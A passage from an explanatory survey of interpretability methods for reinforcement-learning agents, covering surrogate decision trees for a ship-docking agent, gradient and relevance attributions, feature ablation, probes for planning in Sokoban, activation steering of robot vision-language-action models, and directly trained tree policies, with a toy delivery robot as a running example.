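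PIRL queries its teacher repeatedly, as DAgger does. Its programs did well on unfamiliar racing tracks, but Bastani and colleagues point out that networks outperformed them even on cart-pole. Being able to express a rule neatly helps only if the search finds the rule and the program's building blocks suit the task.

### Explaining a ship while it docks

Many robots have continuous controls, such as the force of a motor, rather than a short list of actions. An ordinary decision tree gives the same output for every situation that reaches a given leaf, so it would need many leaves to copy smooth movements. A *linear model tree* has a linear formula in each leaf instead of a fixed output.

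In *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2022) copied a network that docked a ship in a simulation of Trondheim harbour. The network received nine inputs, including the ship's speed and its position relative to the berth and the nearest obstacle. Its five outputs set the force of three thrusters and the angle of two of them.

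The researchers began with randomly sampled situations. They then let the tree steer the ship, added data from its unsuccessful runs and built a new tree, much as DAgger does. The resulting tree had 681 leaves and failed to dock about 3% more often than the network.

In *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees*, Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022) improved the method by controlling the order of the splits. The tree first divided situations by the ship's position and heading relative to the berth, then by the nearest obstacle, and finally by speed. This made the repeated data collection unnecessary and reduced the time needed to build a tree with 50 leaves from 171 to 118 seconds.

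| Tree | Leaves | Average error, as a share of each control's range |
|---|---|---|
| First tree | 681 | 7.6–9.3% |
| Later tree, unrestricted order | 467 | 3.8–7.8% |
| Later tree, fixed order | 100 | 1.8–2.7% |
| Later tree, fixed order | 312 | 1.3–2.2% |

The first tree's errors come from a different set of test runs, so they aren't strictly comparable with the others. The three later trees show more clearly that knowledge of the task can make a surrogate smaller and more accurate.

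Trees with small average errors did not always achieve the same result as the network. In one run close to the harbour wall, the network docked successfully but all three later trees failed. Large errors can also leave the result unchanged, because different combinations of thruster settings can produce the same overall force, and an error in a thruster's angle makes no difference if the thruster is off.

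Each tree ran alongside the network and explained its outputs as they occurred. The credit for an input *f* is:

I = w_f x_f / Σ |w_j x_j|

Here *x* is the value of an input and *w* is its coefficient in the leaf's formula. The sum covers all the inputs, so the sizes of the credits add up to 1. We can treat the delivery robot's formula for Forward, 10 − 8o − 5b, as a leaf. When there is an obstacle and the battery is low, the obstacle gets a credit of −0.62 and the battery gets −0.38.

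This calculation is fast enough to use while the ship is moving. The tree with 312 leaves needs at most 12 comparisons to find a leaf, then a few multiplications. The blur method runs the network hundreds of times to explain one image. Speed was a main reason for choosing these trees over SHAP. *Explainable AI for path following with Model Trees* found that the two methods' explanations seemed comparable for a path-following agent.

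However, the formula can overlook important information. When the path is clear and the battery is charged, both of the delivery robot's inputs are zero, so neither can receive any credit, even though together they are why it goes forward. The same problem may affect the ship. At the berth, the first tree gave most of the credit to the direction and distance of the nearest obstacle. The researchers considered this correct because those inputs were changing while the ship's position relative to the berth was almost constant. But that position is also close to zero at the berth, so the formula would tend to give it little credit anyway.

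The credits also leave out the splits that led to the leaf. If the tree uses one formula near the harbour wall and another in open water, the distance to the wall may determine which formula applies without receiving any credit for it.

The later paper proposes two displays. Developers get detailed graphs of the inputs, outputs and credits, including the difference between the network's actions and the tree's. Ship operators, who may have to intervene quickly, get a picture of the ship with the credits combined into four groups: distance to the berth, speed, obstacles and heading. The researchers had not yet tested either display with its intended users.

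### Explaining the original or replacing it

A surrogate that explains an agent should match it in the states that people ask about, including those where the choice of action matters little. A surrogate that replaces the agent can act differently from it, as long as it performs well and safely in the states that it reaches itself. VIPER's weights suit replacement better, because they put less emphasis on matching the agent in less important states, to keep the reward high.

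The one-split tree, used as an explanation of the delivery robot, would falsely suggest that the robot ignores obstacles when its battery is charged. If the company installed the tree as the controller, that description would be accurate, but the robot would drive at obstacles.

A proof about a surrogate also applies only to that surrogate. Bastani and colleagues proved that their repaired tree never loses at toy Pong, but the proof does not cover the network the tree was copied from. Milani, Zhang and colleagues measured how well their trees performed because they intended to deploy the trees instead of the networks.

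The docking trees only explained the network, which still steered the ship. Gjærum and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently accurate tree could steer instead, which would guarantee that the credits came from the formula controlling the ship. The credits would still leave out the tree's splits, and people would still need to check that the tree docked safely.

Running the tree and the network together lets the system compare their outputs at every step. If they differ substantially, an operator knows not to rely on the explanation. The first docking study found the largest differences in runs where the network itself failed. The explanation might therefore be least accurate for the runs an investigator most needs to understand, such as one where the ship hit the harbour wall. But the researchers also thought a sudden disagreement between the tree and the network could alert someone on board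 before the ship reached the wall.

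## Reading the internals of a trained network

Someone who has a network's weights can study its computation directly instead of through a surrogate's approximation. Methods that do this are post-hoc and model-specific.

### Gradients and Shapley values

A gradient measures how fast an output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay the same. *Gradient saliency* uses it as the credit for each input:

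Sᵢ = ∂f / ∂xᵢ

Here *f* is the output to explain and *xᵢ* is an input. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every pixel of an image, so this method is much faster than the blur method.

The credits depend on which output the engineer picks. Suppose the delivery robot takes a detour because there is an obstacle and its battery is charged (*o* = 1, *b* = 0). Its preference for Detour over Forward is:

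Q(Detour) − Q(Forward) = −3 + 7o + b

The gradient credits the obstacle with 7 and the battery with 1. Its preference for Detour over Charge is:

Q(Detour) − Q(Charge) = 3 − o − 8b

Now the obstacle gets −1 and the battery −8, which reverses their order of importance. Both results are correct. The obstacle is the main reason the robot didn't drive on, and the battery is the main reason it didn't go to its charger.

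The Shapley values for the same decision were both 3/8, because they explained the choice itself. The robot takes a detour only if both differences are positive. The first is positive only when there is an obstacle, and the second only when the battery is charged. Each condition holds in half of the background states, so they share the credit equally. If obstacles were so much worse for the robot that the 7 became 70, the gradient would be ten times larger, but the robot's choices, and therefore the Shapley values, would stay the same.

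Applying both methods to the same outputs makes the comparison fairer:

| Output | Obstacle, gradient | Battery, gradient | Obstacle, Shapley | Battery, Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for Detour over Forward | 7 | 1 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Preference for Detour over Charge | −1 | −8 | −0.5 | 4 |
| Choice of Detour | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 |

In the first two rows, the methods agree on which input matters more. For a simple sum like this, the Shapley value is the gradient times the difference between the input and its average. The battery's sign changes because its reading of 0 is below the average of 1/2.

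The gradient of the choice is zero because a slight change in either reading wouldn't alter the choice. If the readings could take values between 0 and 1, the obstacle reading would have to fall below 3/7, or the battery reading rise above 1/4, before the robot chose a different action. Gradients are therefore useful for explaining how strongly an agent prefers an action, but not its final choice.

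### Passing credit back through the layers

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) starts with the network's output and divides it among the units in the layer before, then divides each unit's share among the units that fed into it, and so on back to the input. The basic rule is:

Rⱼ = Σₖ [ aⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ ] Rₖ

*Rₖ* is the relevance of unit *k* in the later layer, *aⱼ* is the activation of unit *j* in the earlier layer, and *wⱼₖ* is the weight that connects them. Each earlier unit receives relevance in proportion to its contribution to the later unit.

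The delivery robot's network has only one layer. If we treat the constant as an extra input, the robot's preference of 2 for Detour over Charge consists of −1 from the obstacle, 0 from the battery and 3 from the constant. As with the docking trees' formula, a reading of zero gets no credit, even though the battery is why the robot didn't charge. Suppose the engineers had instead used a reading *c* that is 1 when the battery is full. The robot would behave the same way, but the formula would become −5 − o + 8c and the battery would get a relevance of 8. The basic rule also gives black pixels in an image no relevance if the network represents black as zero.

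When an agent plays from images, relevance can spread over many parts of the screen. In 2019, Huber, Schiller and André proposed a selective version of LRP that follows only the most relevant units in each convolutional layer (a layer that scans the image for local patterns). Its maps are easier to read, but they leave out some of what contributed to the output.

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, used a related method called *integrated gradients*, which makes the starting point explicit. It gradually increases the activations from zero to their actual values and averages the gradient along the way:

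credit = a ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αa) dα

Here *a* is a layer's activations, *F* is the rest of the network, and ⊙ is elementwise multiplication. The credits add up to the difference between the output for *a* and the output when the layer's activations are all zero.

Averaging the gradient matters when an effect levels off. Suppose the value of Forward falls by 8 as the obstacle reading rises from 0 to 0.5, then stays constant. At a reading of 1 the gradient is zero, so gradient saliency would attribute no effect to the obstacle. The average gradient from 0 to 1 is −8, which is the full effect.

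### Turning a network's memory into a machine

A recurrent network stores its memory as a list of continuous numbers, which are hard to interpret. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, suspected that such a memory often tracks just a few distinct things. They converted trained networks into *finite-state machines*, which can only be in one of a limited number of states, using five steps:

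1. Run the agent and record its memory and the features it extracts from each observation.
2. Train one autoencoder on the memories and another on the features. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. In this case, the compressed version could contain only the values −1, 0 and 1.
3. Insert both autoencoders into the original network, so that its memory and features pass through these simple codes. If the agent's play gets worse, train the combined network to match the original's action probabilities.
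4. Run the combined network and list the memory codes that occur, the action that goes with each, and the code that follows after each observation.
5. Merge codes that lead to the same behaviour.

The codes are part of the combined network and determine its actions. On artificial tasks where the researchers knew the smallest possible machine, the method found it in 11 of 12 configurations. They then tried six Atari games with four sizes of autoencoder:

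| Game | Original score | Machine's score | States | Distinct observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

The Pong machine with three states didn't use its memory, since each observation led to the same action whatever came before. The Bowling machine ignored the screen and played an opening sequence of actions, then repeated a loop. This is hard to notice by watching the game. The strategy worked because the researchers used deterministic versions of the games, where the same actions always have the same results.

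The Breakout machine scored much lower than the original agent because it got stuck at a rare event. After clearing the first wall of bricks, the player has to press a button to continue. The autoencoders didn't preserve the information needed for this, so the machine waited until time ran out. Even with full access to the network, the method depended on which situations the recordings contained.

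Koul and colleagues did not work out what the states and observations meant in the more complicated games. Merging states can make this harder because, as Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) point out in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, it can combine states with different meanings. For example, a delivery robot with a memory might have one state for going around a parked van and another for going around a pedestrian. If the robot moves the same way in both, the smallest machine has a single state for both. Danesh and colleagues instead start with the unmerged machine and simplify it in ways that preserve the policy's main decision points.

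### Deleting a feature to test it

Hilton and colleagues studied an agent that played CoinRun, a game in which the player jumps over buzzsaws and enemies to reach a coin. They calculated how much the third of five convolutional layers contributed to the network's estimate of success, and grouped the contributions into a few features. They named features by looking at the parts of the screen that activated them most strongly.

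The agent failed about one level in 200, and the features suggested reasons for some of the failures. In one case, an enemy moved in front of a buzzsaw and hid it. The network had no memory, so the agent jumped too far and hit the buzzsaw. In another case, the estimated chance of success fell from 94% to 85% for a single frame, apparently because the network mistook the player's own figure for a buzzsaw.

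Such explanations could be as unreliable as those that Atrey and colleagues tested. Hilton and colleagues therefore edited the network. If a feature detects buzzsaws, removing it should make the agent hit more buzzsaws without affecting its other abilities. They multiplied the next layer's weights by:

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

Here *v* is the direction of the feature in the layer's activations, and *I* is the identity matrix. The result removes any activation along *v* and leaves the rest unchanged. They tested each version on 10,000 levels:

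| Version | Failed at a buzzsaw | Failed at an enemy moving left | Failed at an enemy moving right | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made the agent fail at buzzsaws about 34 times as often but had little effect on other failures. This result is much stronger evidence than a saliency map, because the researchers predicted a specific change and then produced it. Removing the other feature also increased failures at enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can change direction.

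The test also showed that the explanation was incomplete. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it failed at them in 32.2% of levels, so the edited agent must have had another way to detect them. Repeating the edit removed at most about half of this ability before the agent's other skills suffered.

### Finding a plan inside an agent

Recordings of an agent can show where its behaviour usually leads, but not whether the agent represents that outcome in advance. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for such a representation in an agent trained to play Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid, and one bad push can make the level unsolvable. The agent had no explicit model of the game's rules, so it wasn't obvious that it could plan.

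Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan would involve two concepts for each square. The first was whether the player would step onto the square again and, if so, from which direction. The second was whether the player would push a box off the square and, if so, in which direction. Each had five possible values: up, down, left, right and never.

They looked for these concepts using *linear probes*, simple classifiers that try to predict a concept from a network's activations. A probe computes a score for each possible value *k*:

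lₖ = wₖ · g

Here *g* is the list of 32 numbers in the agent's memory at that square, and *wₖ* is a list of weights the probe learns. The probe predicts the value with the highest score.

A powerful probe might solve the puzzle itself and predict the agent's moves without reading its plan. The researchers therefore used probes with only 160 weights and compared them with probes that received the board instead of the agent's memory. The probes that read the memory made far more accurate predictions. Drawn as arrows, these predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. They became more accurate when the agent had to stand still for the first five steps, which gave it more time to compute.

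A successful probe shows that information is present, but the agent might not use it. To test this, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels where the player could take a short or long route, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. They added the probe's "never" weights to the agent's memory at squares on the short route, and added the weights for a direction at a square that led onto the long route. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random weights of a similar size.

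| Layer of the network | Player's route, probe weights | Player's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights sometimes worked too, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the agent's memory of the short route. But the probe weights did better in every layer, especially for box routes in layer 3. The results for random weights varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points.

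These experiments are good evidence that the agent's future moves depend on the representations the researchers found. The evidence that the agent compares different plans is weaker, and comes mainly from examples where the predicted route is blocked at first and then changes to one that works. Bush and colleagues also found that the representations developed during training at about the same time as the agent's ability to benefit from extra thinking time.

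### Steering robots from the inside

A *vision-language-action model* controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction. Developers usually start with a model already trained on images and text, then train it on demonstrations of robot movements. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) examined whether concepts from the earlier training still affected the robot's movements.

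They studied the network's feed-forward layers, whose output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

FFN(x) = Σ fᵢ(x) wᵢ

The input *x* determines the strength *fᵢ* of each vector *wᵢ*. The vectors have the same form as the model's final output, so researchers can list the words each one makes more likely. One vector's list included "slow", "slowest" and "calm". Many vectors still matched recognisable words, even though training had taught the model to output only movements.

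Häon and colleagues steered the robot by choosing a group of vectors with related words and setting their strength to a fixed value. In a simulation with OpenVLA, an open-source robot model, the "fast" vectors made the arm move 27.73% further on average than the "slow" ones. The effect varied a lot with the settings and was slightly reversed in at least one case. These figures measure movement, not task success, which steering might also affect. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) treats this as a central problem and proposes a controller that balances steering against completing the task.

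Häon and colleagues also tested a real robot arm that put a toy penguin in a basket. In ten runs per setting, the "low" vectors produced the lowest movements, while the "high" and random vectors had little effect. Adding "low" or "high" to the instruction worked less well than steering. In a similar test of speed, the "slow" vectors reduced the predicted movements and the "fast" ones did not. The arm carried out only the unsteered movements in this second test, so it doesn't show how the robot would have moved with steering.

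Later work has steered behaviors other than speed and height. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses linear probes to read features from a layer and adjusts the activations to keep those features within a chosen range. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) report in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* that this method changed how a real robot grasped objects and which object it chose.

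### Replacing one task's activations with another's

Grant and colleagues recorded a model's activations during one task and copied them into the same model while it faced a different scene and instruction. In π0.5, a model from Physical Intelligence, they replaced activations in the last two of the 18 layers that generate movements. Excluding near-ties, the arm's movements were closer to the recorded task than to the instructed one 99.6% of the time. The figure for another model, SmolVLA, was 52.1%.

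The researchers repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a real arm. With the copied activations, the robot performed the recorded task in all 26 runs in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. It did so in none of the 49 runs without them and in one of 48 runs with random activations. When the researchers moved the object 10–15 cm, the arm still reached for the object's old position in all 50 runs.

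Grant and colleagues conclude that the model learns movements tied to fixed positions, which would explain why robots often fail when someone moves an object slightly. The experiment shows that the last layers contain a movement towards a particular place, but one might expect this so close to the output, even in a robot that uses its camera well. Without the copied activations, the arm reached for the object in its new position. The results are therefore weaker evidence about how the whole model decides where to move.

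Their work also illustrates the difference between having information and using it. A linear probe was over 99% accurate at identifying the kind of instruction the models had received. Yet when the researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 runs. In simulated scenes with clear visual cues, some models succeeded fairly often without any instruction. The more recent *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) also transfers activations between runs, to try to find where π0.5 and another model process changes in wording.

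### Features that are hard to name or transfer

A single unit in a network can respond to several unrelated things. *Sparse autoencoders* are meant to separate these responses by describing a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 of them on five robot models, with 64 features active at a time, and identified 79 concepts such as objects and types of movement. They also describe other 2026 studies, including one in which researchers used features to steer which object a robot chose when it had no instruction. In another, *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), suppressing features associated with particular events made two models less successful.

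A sparse autoencoder is useful only if it preserves what the robot needs. Grant and colleagues tested this by replacing the original activations with the reconstructed ones and running the robot in simulation. They compared autoencoders that described each step of a planned movement separately with ones that averaged the steps:

| Model | Success with separate steps | Success with averaged steps |
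|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 81% | 3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 80% | 7% |
| X-VLA | 51% | 80% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 80% | 83% |
| SmolVLA | 67.2% | 66.4% |

A method that worked for one model could therefore make another almost useless. Standard quality measures didn't reveal the problem, since the averaged version for π0.5 still reproduced over 95% of the variation in the activations it received. How the researchers inserted the reconstruction also mattered. OpenVLA-OFT no longer failed with averaged steps when they used the reconstruction to adjust the original activations instead of replacing them.

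A company that gives its delivery robot a new kind of network may have to repeat all of this work, and even a similar network may need new labels. Häon and colleagues found that a vector's meaning could change between models and tasks, and that vectors associated with "slow" might make a robot careful or just get it stuck. Their "slow" group for the real arm also included vectors for "safe", so "slow" doesn't fully describe what they changed.

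Some features may have no clear name. In CoinRun, a feature that responded to coins also responded to the part of the screen that displayed the player's speed. Two researchers judged an average of 20% of features to be interpretable in agents trained on 100 levels, compared with 84% in agents trained on 100,000. Their ratings were subjective, and for one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of features interpretable and the other 8.75%. But the agents trained on fewer levels also did much worse on new levels, which suggests that they had memorised details instead of learning to recognise objects.

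Deleting a feature doesn't always help identify what it represents. Grant and colleagues found that deleting a single feature had no effect in 28–92% of the concept-task combinations they tested, probably because several features represented the same concept. In π0.5 and GR00T, however, many deletions made the robot fail most of the time. If a robot can no longer do anything useful, its failure provides little evidence of what the deleted feature represented.

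Engineers can also steer a robot without naming what they change. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) moves a model's activations towards those from earlier successful runs, which might reduce failures without explaining their cause. The activations stayed close to the pattern of earlier successes when steered runs succeeded, but often drifted back towards the pattern of earlier failures when they failed. The drift could partly result from the failure itself, since a robot that has dropped a cup sees a different scene.

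## Policies whose structure can be read directly

Engineers would have less need to probe or delete a network's features if they could read the agent's controller from the start. For the delivery robot, a decision tree with two splits is enough:

1. Is the battery low? If it is, charge.
2. If it isn't, is there an obstacle ahead? If there is, take a detour. If there isn't, go forward.

This tree chooses the same action as the robot's network in all four states. VIPER would obtain it by copying the network. Learning the tree directly from rewards is harder because the usual way of training networks doesn't work on trees.

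A small change to a network's weights changes its output slightly, so training can use the gradient to adjust the weights in the direction that increases the return. A decision tree's output can instead change abruptly. Suppose the tree's first split tests whether the battery reading is above 0.5. The reading is always 0 or 1, so moving the cut-off to 0.6 changes none of the robot's actions, and the gradient is zero. Moving it past 1 makes the robot stop charging altogether. Changing which input the split tests is just as abrupt, since there is nothing halfway between testing the battery and testing for an obstacle.

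### Soft splits hardened after training

In 2020 Silva, Gombolay and colleagues trained trees with *soft* splits and converted them into ordinary trees afterwards. A soft split combines all the inputs and sends part of the decision down each branch:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(w · x − c)))

Here *x* is the list of inputs, *w* their weights, *c* the cut-off and *α* the steepness of the curve. The tree gives one branch a share of *p* and the other 1 − *p*, then blends the outputs of the leaves. Every part of this calculation has a useful gradient, but the calculation is hard for a person to read. Engineers harden the tree by keeping only the most heavily weighted input at each split, sending the whole decision down one branch, and keeping only the most likely action at each leaf.

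Hardening can ruin a good policy. Suppose the delivery robot's soft tree learns a first split with the score 2o + 3b − 1. The score is negative only when the path is clear and the battery is charged, and the robot then goes forward. Otherwise, a second split tests the battery and chooses Charge or Detour. With a steep enough curve, this soft tree behaves exactly like the robot's network. Hardening the first split removes the obstacle term and leaves 3b − 1, so the robot goes forward whenever its battery is charged, even towards an obstacle, and never reaches the Detour leaf.

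Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, adapted the method to continuous controls and measured how much hardening the tree lowered its score. On a pole-balancing task, the score fell from the maximum of 1,000 to 5. In a simulation of steering a car along a curving lane, it fell from 465 to −43,526. Silva and Gombolay, who helped develop the original method, co-wrote this paper. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, left hardened trees out of their comparison because the trees did no better than random actions.

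### Keeping the splits hard during training

Paleja and colleagues' own method, the *interpretable continuous control tree* (ICCT), hardens the splits at every step of training instead of at the end. When the agent acts, each split tests one input and follows one branch. The gradient is calculated as if the splits were still soft, a technique called the straight-through trick. This gradient is only approximate, but the rewards come from the tree that people will read. In the example above, the delivery robot would drive at obstacles during training and lose reward, so later updates could correct the fault.

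Each leaf of an ICCT contains a linear formula, as in the docking trees, but the designer limits how many inputs the formula can use. In one tree for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, each formula uses a single input. One path applies when the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 m/s and the craft is rotating in the positive direction. The main engine's output is then 2.1 times the craft's angle plus 0.2, and the side engines' output is 9.8 times the angle minus 0.5. Anyone can check this calculation, but understanding why 9.8 is a good number or predicting where the craft will be in ten seconds takes some knowledge of physics.

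*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) uses the same trick to train trees with no formulas in their leaves. In its method, SYMPOL, each split stores a score and a cut-off for every input but tests only the input with the highest score. Only the policy has to be readable, so the critic that helps train it remains an ordinary neural network.

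Trees like these are unstable to train. If the delivery robot's first split switched from testing the battery to testing the obstacle, every state could end up at a different leaf. SYMPOL therefore increases the amount of experience it collects before each update, ending with 128 times the initial amount. It also increases the amount of data used in each gradient calculation.

Marton and colleagues emphasise that SYMPOL has no "information loss", because its policy needs no conversion after training. This follows from the design and does not show how well the tree performs. On their version of Lunar Lander, SYMPOL scored −57 and a neural network scored 241. Paleja and colleagues give 200 as the threshold for a successful landing.

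### Turning the questions into actions

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) changes the task so that any solution to it is a decision tree. It adds actions that let the agent ask about an input, such as "is the battery reading above 0.5?" The agent chooses each action using only the upper and lower limits it has learned from these questions, not the actual readings. The limits reset after each real action.

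The delivery robot would start each decision with only the information that both readings lie between 0 and 1. It could check whether the battery reading is above 0.5 and, if so, charge. If not, it could check the obstacle reading before choosing between Detour and Forward. A neural network can learn this policy with standard methods, after small changes to how those methods update their values. To extract the tree, a program starts with no results, finds which check the network would choose, and repeats this for each possible result. The tree then replaces the network and makes exactly the same decisions.

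Each question carries a small penalty, which favours short trees. Asking about the battery first takes an average of 1.5 questions if the four states are equally common. Asking about the obstacle first always takes two, because the choice of action still depends on the battery. The penalty therefore leads to the tree with two splits instead of one with three.

On a simulated production task, where making one item requires others, this method and VIPER got the best possible score. The new trees averaged a depth of 3.9, while VIPER's had a depth of 6. VIPER had copied unnecessary details of its teacher's behaviour. In another task, the agent chose between a slow lane and two faster lanes with potholes. One of the three training algorithms produced trees with an average depth of only 1 and a score of 45.4. Staying in the slow lane throughout would earn 45, so these trees had probably learned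 little else. Marton and colleagues add that the modified task is harder than the original, which limits the method to simple problems.

### Searching for the best small tree

The delivery robot has so few possible trees that someone could test them all. A full tree with two levels has three splits, each testing one of two inputs, and four leaves, each with one of three actions. That makes 2³ × 3⁴ = 648 trees. Vos and Verwer estimate that their smallest test problem, a 4 × 4 grid, has about ten billion possible trees with three levels.

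They use mixed-integer linear programming, which can find the best solution without trying each one. Their method, OMDT, searches for the tree with the highest expected return:

maximise Σ x(s, a) R(s, a)

R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and x(s, a) is how often the agent takes that action there, with later occasions discounted. One set of constraints makes the agent leave each state as often as it starts or arrives there, after discounting. Another sets x(s, a) to zero unless the tree chooses *a* in *s*. Given enough time, the solver can prove that no better tree of that size exists.

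Vos and Verwer limited the trees to three levels, or eight leaves, and allowed two hours for each of 13 problems. In eight problems the trees came close to the best policy of any size, and in seven the solver proved that its tree was the best possible. For a robot moving through a three-dimensional grid, a tree with seven splits performed as well as a tree with 68 splits that copied the best policy exactly.

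OMDT matched or beat VIPER on 11 of the 13 problems. In a game where the agent must cross slippery ice without falling into holes, VIPER used some of its small tree's splits to copy the teacher's behaviour in an area that the tree's own policy never reached, which left too few splits for the area it did reach. OMDT avoids this because it optimises the tree's own return.

OMDT needs a complete list of the states and the probabilities of moving between them, which is not available for a street full of pedestrians. It did worse than VIPER within a two-hour limit on noughts and crosses, which has only 2,424 states.

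### Comparing the results

| Source | Task | Size of directly trained tree | Its score | Copied tree's score | Unrestricted policy's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topin and colleagues, 2021 | Potholes | Depth 9.7 | 49.2 | 46.3 (depth 9.2) | 50 |
| Paleja and colleagues, 2022 | Lunar Lander, continuous | 8 leaves | 258 | 185 (32 leaves) | 299 |
| Paleja and colleagues, 2022 | Lane keeping | 16 leaves | 459 | 395 (16 leaves) | 478 |
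| Paleja and colleagues, 2022 | Multi-lane ring road | 16 leaves | 1,280 | 1,249 (31 leaves) | 1,240 |
| Paleja and colleagues, 2022 | Figure-of-eight road | 16 leaves | 1,089 | 1,114 (16 leaves) | 1,104 |
| Vos and Verwer, 2023 | Slippery ice, 12 × 12 | Up to 8 leaves | 0.68 | 0.19 (up to 8 leaves) | 1 |
| Vos and Verwer, 2023 | Noughts and crosses | Up to 8 leaves | 0.43 | 0.80 (up to 8 leaves) | 1 |
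| Marton and colleagues, 2024 | Cart-pole | About 50 nodes | 500 | 476 (about 290 nodes) | 500 |
| Marton and colleagues, 2024 | Pendulum | About 50 nodes | −323 | −854 (about 290 nodes) | −191 |
| Marton and colleagues, 2024 | Lunar Lander | About 50 nodes | −57 | −150 (about 290 nodes) | 241 |

The unrestricted policy is the best neural network in the tests by Paleja and colleagues and by Marton and colleagues, and the mathematical optimum in the other tests. Higher scores are better, but only scores in the same row are comparable. The ICCTs here use two inputs in each leaf's formula. The node counts for Marton and colleagues' trees are averages over all their tasks.

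The directly trained tree beats the copied one in eight of the ten rows, but this overstates the benefit of direct training. Each result comes from researchers testing a method they were introducing, and Paleja and colleagues compared ICCTs with formulas in their leaves to copied trees without them. Much of the advantage in the table probably comes from the formulas, because ICCTs trained without them scored much closer to the copied trees. These simpler ICCTs were clearly better than the copied trees at balancing a pole, somewhat better on the multi-lane ring road, and clearly worse on the figure-of-eight road.

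Marton and colleagues made their copied trees with a simplified version of VIPER. That seems fair for small trees, since they found that it performed similarly to the original. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) repeats this finding.

### Equations and logic rules

A policy can also be an equation. A robot might steer by multiplying its distance from the middle of the pavement by one number and its heading error by another, then adding the results. Gradient descent can adjust the numbers but not the form of the equation, such as whether it contains a squared term. In 2021, Landajuela and colleagues searched for the form by training a neural network to propose equations and rewarding it according to how well each one controlled the agent. Once the search is over, the chosen equation controls the agent without the network.

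The delivery robot's three value formulas are short equations, but a reader has to compare them to discover that the robot always charges when its battery is low. The tree shows this in its first line. But for smooth movements such as steering, an equation is usually shorter than a tree.

Logic rules are useful when the number of objects varies. The rule "if any object is in the way and the battery isn't low, take a detour" applies whether one parked van is in the way or five. A tree with a fixed list of inputs might need a separate split for each van. *Differentiable inductive logic programming* gives each candidate rule an adjustable weight and lets statements be partly true during training, so that gradients can show which rules help. Marton and colleagues point out that trees can compare a reading with a learned cut-off. However, a logic rule about nearby objects needs someone to define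 "near", or another method to learn it.

### Finding a wrongly learned goal

A *concept bottleneck* makes an agent convert its input into named concepts and use only those to choose an action. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) describes agents called SCoBots that work this way. A SCoBot first lists the objects on the screen and their properties, such as position and colour. Functions chosen by people then calculate relations between the objects, such as distance, and a decision tree uses the results to choose an action. The researchers copied the tree from a small neural network that received the same concepts, so the tree is readable mainly because of its inputs rather than its training.

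SCoBots revealed a fault in agents that play Pong. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball, so its position is a good guide to the ball's. An agent can learn to follow the paddle instead of the ball and still win. Saliency maps suggested that ordinary deep agents had sensible reasons for their moves. But when the researchers hid the opponent's paddle but left the opponent in play, a deep agent couldn't catch the ball.

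Delfosse and colleagues corrected this by removing the distance between the two paddles from the concepts a SCoBot could use, so it had to rely on the ball. An engineer can do this only after recognising that the concept is misleading. The correction could fail if the agent could infer the opponent's position from another input.

Marton and colleagues found a similar fault in an agent trained on a grid game, where it had to avoid lava and reach a goal. The goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The SYMPOL agent solved the task, but its tree showed that it had only learned to follow a wall and not step into lava. When the researchers moved the goal or the lava, the agent got stuck, and so did neural networks. After training with random positions, the SYMPOL agent solved the new versions.

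In both games, changing the environment would have revealed the fault even without a readable policy, but someone would have had to think of that particular change. Reading the policy suggests what to try. The grid game is weaker evidence of this benefit because its designers built it to test for this kind of mistake.

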